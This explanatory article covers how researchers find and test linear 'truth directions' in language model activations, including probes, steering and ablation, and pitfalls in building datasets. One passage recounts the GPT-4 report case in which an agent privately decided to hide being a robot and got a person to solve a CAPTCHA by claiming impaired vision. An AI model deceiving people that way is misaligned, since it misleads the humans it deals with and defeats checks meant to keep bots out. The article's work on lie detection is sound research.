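# Directions for truth and logic inside language models, and how they are found

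## What it means for a model to hold truth in a direction

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Before each prediction, it turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revises those lists many times. Since about 2022, researchers have reported that the lists differ between true and false sentences, and that much of the difference lies along a single line through the space of possible lists. They call such a line a truth direction. Researchers have also looked for directions that mark logical properties, such as whether one statement follows from another.

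The claim that a model "holds truth in a direction" can mean several things, some of which have much better evidence than others. Telling them apart requires some technical detail.

### From text to activations

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, which is an ordered list of numbers learned in training.

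The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. In "The city of Paris is in Japan.", the vector at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence, while the vector at "Paris" cannot reflect "Japan" because that word comes later. Most studies of truth directions therefore read the vector at the end of a statement.

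A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running total at each token position:

activation after layer L = embedding + update from layer 1 + update from layer 2 + … + update from layer L

Each layer's update is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream works as shared memory.

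An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, for one input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

None of the 4,096 positions in the list has a meaning fixed in advance. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a single number, such as the 1,207th, to represent truth. It makes more sense to look for a weighted combination of many numbers, and a direction specifies the weights.

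### Directions and what researchers do with them

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. To compare an activation with it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to get their dot product.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the truth direction were (0.6, 0.8). A true statement with activation (3, 1) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A false one with activation (1, −2) would score 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. An activation of (−1, 4) would also score 2.6, because the dot product depends only on the part of the activation that lies along the direction, called its projection. When the direction has length 1, as it does here, the dot product gives the projection's length, with a minus sign if the projection points opposite to the direction.

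Representing truth may take more than one direction. A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions it needs. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) point the same way, so together they span only a line, which has rank 1. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles, so they span a plane, which has rank 2. A plane is still a very small part of a space with 4,096 dimensions.

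Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two separately computed truth directions is therefore far more than chance would give, even though the angle between them is over 70 degrees.

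The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with one learned direction. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation, take the dot product s, and convert it into a probability of "true" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the direction until statements labelled true score high and those labelled false score low. A simpler method uses the average activation of true statements minus the average activation of false ones as the direction. The probe is separate from the language model and takes only the activation as input, not the text.

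Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. If two true statements score 5 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores the false items higher.

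Probing leaves a model's activations unchanged, whereas steering and ablation alter them while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding four times (0.6, 0.8) to the false statement's (1, −2) gives (3.4, 1.2), which raises the score from −1.0 to 3.0. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies in a direction or subspace. Removing the part along (0.6, 0.8) changes the true statement's (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero. How either change affects later layers has to be tested by experiment. The layers add their updates, but each computes its update non-linearly, so, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues, the architecture alone does not guarantee that an added vector will have a predictable effect further on.

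### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a model holds truth in a direction rests on a more general conjecture about neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it this way. A direction in activation space can represent a concept, so that an activation's projection on the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The conjecture goes back to the vectors of early language models, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender.

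The hypothesis has a strong form, in which directions represent all the concepts a network uses, and a weak form, in which they represent some of them. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that almost nothing could refute the weak form, since its defenders can always reply that a concept without a direction was not one of the "some". Even so, many papers invoke it to justify linear methods. Hewitt (2026) argues against this practice in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using examples of steering that behaves non-linearly.

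Lee and colleagues sensibly propose limiting the claim to a particular model, a particular place in it, a particular feature and a particular dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the model did represent the board linearly, in terms of whose piece it was rather than its colour. Similarly, a probe for truth that fails may have failed because the model represents a closely related feature instead.

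### Four claims

Work on truth directions makes at least four distinct claims, and papers often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that a linear probe can read truth off the activations. This requires a high score on labelled statements that the probe did not see in training, and there is plenty of such evidence. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on the open model Qwen3-32B, froze it, and tested it in 15 fine-tuned versions of that model on 200 held-out statements. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. A high AUROC can overstate how well a probe would work as an alarm. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the median hit rate in the same test was only 50%. A probe may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control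 task in which researchers assign labels to words at random. If a probe does just as well on the random labels, its success is very little evidence about the model.

Even if truth can be read linearly from statements about cities, reading it from statements about arithmetic may require a quite different direction. Showing that a single direction serves many kinds of statement therefore requires evidence of transfer. Researchers find the direction on one set of statements and test it, unchanged, on another with a different topic or grammar. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of that type. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true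 ones. Testing only affirmative sentences at layer 7 would have missed this failure, which disappeared in the middle layers. A single direction can also fail partially. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of fourteen models, found that a single axis captures less of the truth signal than a full linear probe does, and that the gap grows with the share of facts the model cannot produce.

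A direction that transfers widely might still track one of the many properties that merely tend to accompany truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which asks what would justify calling an internal representation a belief, mentions "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners" as examples. Test sets have to cover settled, uncontroversial facts, because otherwise nobody could label them, and on such facts these properties nearly coincide with truth. Higher scores on more statements of the same sort therefore can't show whether the direction tracks truth or one of these other properties. Showing that requires statements for which truth and the other property differ.

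A direction that appears to track truth may instead track how plausible the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each of their statements. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain sentences about cities but −0.63 for the negated versions, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the relation reversed, which is good evidence that the truth signal is more than plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements cannot separate what is true from what is "commonly believed". More recently, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists a similar limitation: its truth probes generalise well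 to other datasets but may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

We also need to distinguish truth from what the model believes. The two agree wherever the model has its facts right, so we can tell which one a direction tracks only from the model's mistakes. If the model consistently gives the wrong capital for some country, a direction that tracks belief should mark that wrong answer as true.

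The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its answers. Probing cannot establish this, because a signal could form as a by-product and have no effect downstream. Lee and colleagues distinguish between how a representation forms (from input to activation) and how the model uses it (from activation to output). To test for use, one has to intervene by steering along the direction or ablating it, then check whether the answers change as the claim predicts, and change more than they do under a random intervention of similar size.

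In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that most of what a truth probe relies on can make little difference to the model. They split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into many smaller components and ablated selected groups of them. Ablating components that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped up to 27% of its true/false answers. Ablating equally large groups that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random components. Marks and Tegmark found the converse: a direction computed from probable and improbable text classified truth poorly but could still push a model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", so an effect on the answers does not prove that a direction represents truth.

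Researchers look for these directions mainly because they hope to detect when a model says something that it represents as false. Marks and Tegmark cite a case from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which an agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. It then got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The lie was evident from the notes, but a direction that tracked the model's beliefs might expose a lie even without such written evidence.

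## How training can produce a linear truth signal

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Nobody labels that text as true or false, and a good predictor has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. So it is not obvious why training should produce a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

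*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. The hypothesis is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can predict text better by working out whether the text so far is true. For example, if a text begins by calling the moon landing a hoax, a model that detects the falsehood can give a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat. The idea is close to the proposal in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) that models infer what kind of author is writing.

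### Do false statements cluster?

To check the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 events with a definite label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If false events were distributed randomly across articles, the probability that two events from one article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

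This evidence is weaker than it seems. Annotators judged events from the article alone, according to *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), so an event counts as false when the article presents it as not having happened. For example, "The army did not attack the city" contains a certain-false event, but the sentence may well be true. The articles are also less varied than the web text that models train on. They come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. The check shows that events presented as not having happened cluster together. Falsehoods plausibly cluster too, since some writers are much less reliable than others, but this corpus doesn't measure that.

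### A world with one hidden bit

The rest of the argument uses an artificial world designed so that falsehoods cluster. Every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. For each text, the generator draws a hidden truth bit, which is "true" with probability ρ. If the bit is true, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random from the full list of attributes. Style and vocabulary don't depend on the bit, so a model can infer it only by comparing the first attribute with the correct one.

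How much would knowing the bit help a model predict the second attribute? Suppose that half of the texts are true and the list of attributes is very long. A model that ignores the bit does best by giving half its probability to the correct attribute and spreading the other half over the whole list. Its loss, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. On a true text the loss is 1 bit, whereas a model with access to the bit would lose nothing. On a false text, the model gives each attribute half the probability it could have given, which again costs 1 bit more than necessary. Knowing the bit therefore saves 1 bit per text. The general formula is the binary entropy of ρ:

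saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

When 99% of texts are true, ignoring whether a text is true adds only about 0.014 bits of loss on a true text but 6.6 bits on a false one. Tracking truth therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.08 bits, mostly because of the rare false texts. Training on a mostly accurate corpus would still reward a truth signal, but much less strongly.

### How one layer can compute the signal

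Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a model small enough to analyse in detail. It has one layer and no MLP, and its attention averages over the tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides the averaged vector by its length. Each token has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that raises its probability as the next token.

After training, the layer had learned to make these contributions:

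- "France" adds to the output coordinate for Paris and subtracts from the input coordinate for France.
- "Paris" adds to the input coordinate for France and subtracts from the output coordinate for Paris.
- "Rome" adds to the input coordinate for Italy and subtracts from the output coordinate for Rome.

The first subject thus produces a prediction, from which the model subtracts the attribute that actually follows. If every contribution has size 1, the contributions for "France Paris" cancel and leave a vector of squared length 0. For "France Rome", the sum has +1 for Paris, −1 for France, +1 for Italy and −1 for Rome, so its squared length is 4.

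True and false activations can differ in length without being linearly separable. Compare the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" with the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Both sets contain the same four tokens, and before normalisation the layer only adds up the tokens' contributions, so the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones. Their dot products with any fixed direction therefore also have the same sum, so no direction can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

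Normalisation removes this obstacle. At the first attribute, the activation also contains the token's own embedding and a position marker, each of length 1 and at right angles to everything else. Attention averages the contributions of two tokens, which halves them, so the mismatch in a false pair adds 1 to the squared length instead of 4. The squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length changes the position marker's coordinate from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.65 on that coordinate classifies every pair correctly.

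The truth direction in this example is therefore the axis of the position marker, which carries no information about any fact. It works because the marker starts out the same size in every text, so its size after normalisation reveals the length of the whole vector. Ravfogel and colleagues prove both halves of the result: without normalisation no linear separator exists, and with it one does, as long as the contributions are not zero. (Their proof leaves out the halving when it computes the lengths. This overstates the gap but doesn't affect the conclusion.)

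Normalisation also makes the signal useful for prediction. At the second subject, "Japan", the first pair again cancels if it was true. This shortens the vector, so dividing by its length magnifies the score for "Tokyo", and the model predicts "Tokyo" with more confidence. If the text began "France Rome", the leftover score for "Paris" equals the score for "Tokyo", so the model's prediction is less certain.

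Another of their theorems shows that, in a simplified version of the model, three steps of training are enough to produce these weights, two on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second. This works even if every training text is true, so the clustering of falsehoods is not necessary in this model. The clustering does seem to matter once the model can also learn where to attend. When trained only on true texts, such a model soon attended almost entirely to the current token, which cut it off from the first pair, and no truth signal formed.

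### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all the weights of a one-layer model, including the embeddings and attention, on a world with 512 subjects in which 99% of texts were true. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the facts. It gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even in false texts, where this was a bad prediction. A linear truth signal appeared much later, and abruptly, after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million texts). At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false texts.

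The order makes sense because a model cannot detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has stored "Paris". Raising the share of true texts delayed the second phase. The signal still emerged when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were. As the theory predicts, linear classifiers did no better than guessing on the vectors just before normalisation but succeeded on those just after it.

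The two phases also appeared in a replication with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where someone works. The researchers made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind. They then joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false, and trained small transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers. By the end of training, the final layer separated true from false texts almost perfectly. This shows that the effect also occurs with ordinary wording and a more realistic architecture. But the researchers again created the clustering themselves by pairing the sentences, and they trained each model on only one type of fact, so the experiment does not explain why a single direction would work for both cities and arithmetic.

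### Evidence from full-size models

If tracking truth helps a model predict real pretraining text, false statements in a prompt should make the model less confident in the facts that follow. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. They then steered the model by adding three times the difference of means to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

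These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish where the effect comes from. It could come from clustering in the pretraining text, or from the model's general tendency to continue whatever pattern a prompt sets up.

A more direct test is to follow a real model through pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved at intervals during training. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model could complete a fact that followed either true or false statements, and whether a linear probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false. They also used the difference in entropy to measure how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

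| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The entropy gap kept growing after memorisation had slowed, which resembles the second phase. But the truth signal began to rise while the model was still learning most of the facts, with no abrupt transition. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route, and on this evidence it is probably not the main one in large models.

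Later work also finds a gradual rise. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3, a more recent open model. Their false statements used an answer that was true of someone else, so that the answer alone would be of little use in predicting the label. With a million labelled examples, the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter version was 0.71 after 10,000 steps, 0.85 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.89 in the finished base model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 0.82 after 15,000 steps, then 0.90 and 0.93 at the same two later points. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, raised both scores by about another 0.01. Post-training also changes the geometry of truth directions, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

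Rising probe scores do not by themselves show when a truth direction appeared, because scores can also rise as the model learns more facts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied moral content in a smaller OLMo model. Probes began to pick out sentences with morally loaded words after 1,000 training steps, but needed about 5,000 when the moral difference depended on context, as between lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. A truth probe that works very early in training may likewise be responding to vocabulary.

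There is some evidence that a direction formed during pretraining survives later training. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models answer truthfully. The probes' accuracy rose early and then fluctuated. They then used a difference-of-means vector from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining to steer the finished chat model. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, while a vector computed from the chat model itself raised it to 70%.

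Models' use of truth in their answers develops less steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo-3 checkpoints obviously true and false claims with their labels, then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance jumped up and down between checkpoints, as the models switched between judging what was true and judging what merely sounded true. The researchers tested the models' answers, not their activations, so a truth direction may have been present throughout without consistently controlling the output.

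### What the signal would count as true

In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most texts about a subject repeated the same error, the mechanism would store the error and treat the correction as a mismatch. Choosing false attributes at random is another simplification, since real errors are often plausible and consistent with one another.

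Whether a model favors correct answers can depend on how consistent the errors in its training data are. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half of their combined probability. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%. When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43% and 49%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

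The experiment measured predictions, not truth directions. Some false rules also did worse than others. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution did better, receiving 56%. Krestnikov had expected models to prefer correct solutions because they are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not. Even so, the main result suggests that learning to predict text does not reliably lead models to favour truth over an equally common, consistent falsehood.

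## Building the true and false statements

A search for a truth direction picks up whatever differs between the true statements and the false ones. If the true statements also tend to be shorter or contain fewer negations, the direction may track length or negation instead of truth.

Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on the 790 pairs of right and wrong answers in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA. The classifier used six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations, without the question. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, mostly because of the negations. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, the same method reached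 0.97, because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A probe trained on HaluEval QA could therefore score very well while measuring little except length.

In the extreme case, truth coincides with another property in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes training data in which the true answer is always the one the instructions call for. A probe trained on such data cannot learn to distinguish truth from agreement with the instructions, even if the activations represent truth linearly.

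### Simple statements about cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark tried to keep such accidents out of their datasets, which several later studies reuse. Their main sets each follow one sentence template on one topic:

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | True |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
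| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True |

Two more sets join city statements into conjunctions ("both … and …") and disjunctions ("either … or …").

Marks and Tegmark kept the statements simple because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, not measure its knowledge. A probe can hardly detect that a statement is true if the model cannot distinguish it from a false one. They therefore used only cities with more than 500,000 people, and left out city-states and cities that share a name. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed words with more than one good translation. They also tried to avoid controversy, but one of their examples of a true statement puts Sevastopol in Ukraine, although Russia annexed the city in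 2014.

Each city appears in one true sentence and one false one. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences. Suppose 20 of 100 cities were in China. If the false countries were drawn evenly from 50, "China" would end 20 true sentences but only one or two false ones, so a probe could treat the word itself as a sign of truth. Drawing in proportion puts "China" at the end of about 16 false sentences, which removes most of that clue.

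Marks and Tegmark also balanced their compound sentences so that about half would be true. They drew the two parts of each sentence independently, so if each part of "both A and B" had a 50% chance of being true, only a quarter of those sentences would be true. They instead gave each part a probability of 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes both parts true half the time. For "either A or B" they used 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which makes both parts false half the time.

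They also tested their probes on three existing collections of messier statements. One consists of claims written by an early GPT-3 model and labelled by people. The labellers marked "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, although it is true in botany but not in cooking. A probe that tracked the model's knowledge perfectly could be scored as wrong on such a statement.

### Separating truth from likely text

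Careful balancing of words leaves a bigger problem in place, which is that most false sentences about cities are also unlikely sentences. The correlation of +0.85 between truth and text probability on the city statements is even higher on the translations, at +0.95. Adding "not" reverses the sign, giving −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. Four sentences are enough to see why the negated sets help:

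| Sentence | True? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, truth and likelihood coincide, so a probe could learn either. Over all four rows, each label goes once with likely text and once with unlikely text, and likelihood no longer helps to predict the label. (Negation can also change which direction separates true from false, which is a separate difficulty.)

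Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, but most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probes may just have benefited from seeing the word "not". The number comparisons are better evidence, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved transfer, even though the other datasets look nothing like number comparisons. This suggests that training on opposites cancels out features that merely correlate with truth in one of the two sets.

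The "likely" dataset tests whether probes trained only on likelihood can separate true statements from false ones. It has 10,000 passages that state no particular fact. LLaMA-13B wrote each passage, which ends with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. The probes mentioned earlier that did worse than chance where truth and likelihood conflict were trained on these passages. They were accurate on the translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide.

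A more recent experiment confirms that adding negated statements to the training data keeps a probe from tracking likelihood instead of truth, but it also reveals a different confound. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on the city and translation statements and their negations. To make false answers more likely than true ones, they added examples to the prompt in which a scoring rule rewarded false answers. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

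They then asked the model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.07. A version of the probe trained on the same statements in chat format did little better, at 0.11.

Von Klinski and colleagues addressed this problem with more varied training data. They added yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. They also added a third topic, chemical symbols. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on both tests. They note that this is unsurprising, since they chose the new data to break the link between truth and obedience. Passing a fixed set of such tests also doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost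 perfectly on all three of their confound tests, but only 0.17 when the model was instructed to play a character with false beliefs.

### How much the wording gives away

A direct way to look for accidental clues is to predict the labels without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for the Marks and Tegmark datasets with a classifier whose only input is which words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of letters occur in a statement. It trains on labelled statements, as a probe would, and has no other information about the world. Garg calls its accuracy the floor, because a probe must score higher to give evidence that the language model adds anything to the wording. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.50.

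| Dataset | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 |
| Translations | 0.65 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 |
| Larger than | 0.99 |
| Smaller than | 0.97 |
| City conjunctions | 0.56 |
| City disjunctions | 0.53 |
| Company facts | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 |

The city statements work well, but the number comparisons are flawed because the number words themselves predict whether a statement is true. For example, most sentences that contain "larger than fifty" are true, since nearly every number in the set is above the fifties. A probe with 99% accuracy on new sentences of this type may have learned only such patterns.

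Transfer is a better test, because wording clues from one dataset rarely help on another. Garg trained the wording classifier on one set, tested it on a different one, and compared it with the difference-of-means probes that Marks and Tegmark had reported for LLaMA-2:

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
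| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg expresses the advantage over wording as a share of the possible improvement, or "headroom":

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, the first row gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes use information beyond the wording. In the last two rows, the wording clues reverse between training and test. "Than fifty" predicts a true sentence in one number set and a false one in the other, so the wording classifier gets every answer wrong. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly, which suggests that it also tracked something other than truth.

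A stronger classifier might find wording clues that this one missed, which would raise the floor. The floor also doesn't show whether true statements are more likely as text than false ones. On the city statements, the wording classifier does no better than guessing, because knowing that "Paris" and "France" belong together takes knowledge from outside the training set. Yet truth and text probability correlate at +0.85 on those statements, so researchers need to check for both wording clues and text probability.

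### A shortcut in a test of deduction

Datasets for logic can leak their answers too. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) used a multi-step deduction test called PrOntoQA as one of its comparison tasks. Each item lists rules about made-up categories, followed by a question about an individual. For example, if all blints are snicks, all snicks are cumps and Hannah is a blint, is Hannah a cump? It takes two steps to deduce that she is.

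In an early build of the test, every question with the answer "false" asked about a category that the rules never mentioned. Answering "true" whenever the category appeared in the text and "false" otherwise could therefore get all 800 items right without any deduction. The open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.998 on that build.

In the corrected build, every queried category appears in the rules. Some false items rely on a fallacy, such as concluding that Hannah is a grix because all grixes are cumps and Hannah is a cump. Others concern an unrelated branch of the rules. The rules are also in random order, so a model can't use their position to find the answer. Qwen3-8B's score dropped to 0.736, losing more than half of its margin over chance. Gemma-4-12B scored 0.989 on the same items, so the corrected test is still solvable.

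A probe trained on the early build could have reached near-perfect accuracy by detecting whether a word was repeated, and researchers could easily have mistaken the direction it found for one that represents logical consequence. Kean and Boix-Adsera guard against a similar clue in their main logic task. They use equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments both when the rule is negated and when it is not, so negation in the rule does not predict the label.

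### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Even a perfectly balanced dataset takes its labels from the world, whereas a probe reads the model. An atlas settles that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a small model may have learned nothing about Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should distinguish three cases, according to the support that a statement has in the model's stored knowledge:

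- **True:** the probability of the statement reaches a set threshold.
- **False:** the probability of its negation reaches a threshold.
- **Neither:** both probabilities fall short.

With thresholds of 0.8, a statement with probability 0.95 counts as true for the model, and one whose negation has probability 0.97 counts as false. A statement counts as neither if it and its negation both have probability 0.5.

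Labeling every statement either true or false causes problems in both training and use. In training, the probe has to separate some activations that may contain no verdict on the statement, which makes it more likely to learn some other feature that predicts the labels. In use, it has to classify every new statement as true or false. If statements unknown to the model scored near the middle, a cautious user could ignore them.

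Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Roughly 6,250 of these were "neither" statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They invented names by splitting real ones into short overlapping groups of letters and chaining groups together at the frequencies found in real names. They then checked that the invented names did not exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 had no match in a geographical database, and 219 of those also had no match in a web search.

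One study trained three kinds of probe on only true and false statements, and let them abstain when their scores did not clearly favour one label. The probes still often classified "neither" statements confidently as true or false. Unknown statements therefore did not gather in the middle as hoped, at least for these probes.

Probes trained on all three labels did much better, but unlike the others, they had seen examples of the third class. The invented names could also be an accidental clue. Every "neither" statement contains made-up words and no true or false statement does, so a probe could recognise the third class by its unfamiliar names even if the model doesn't represent a lack of support for a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts from after a model's training.

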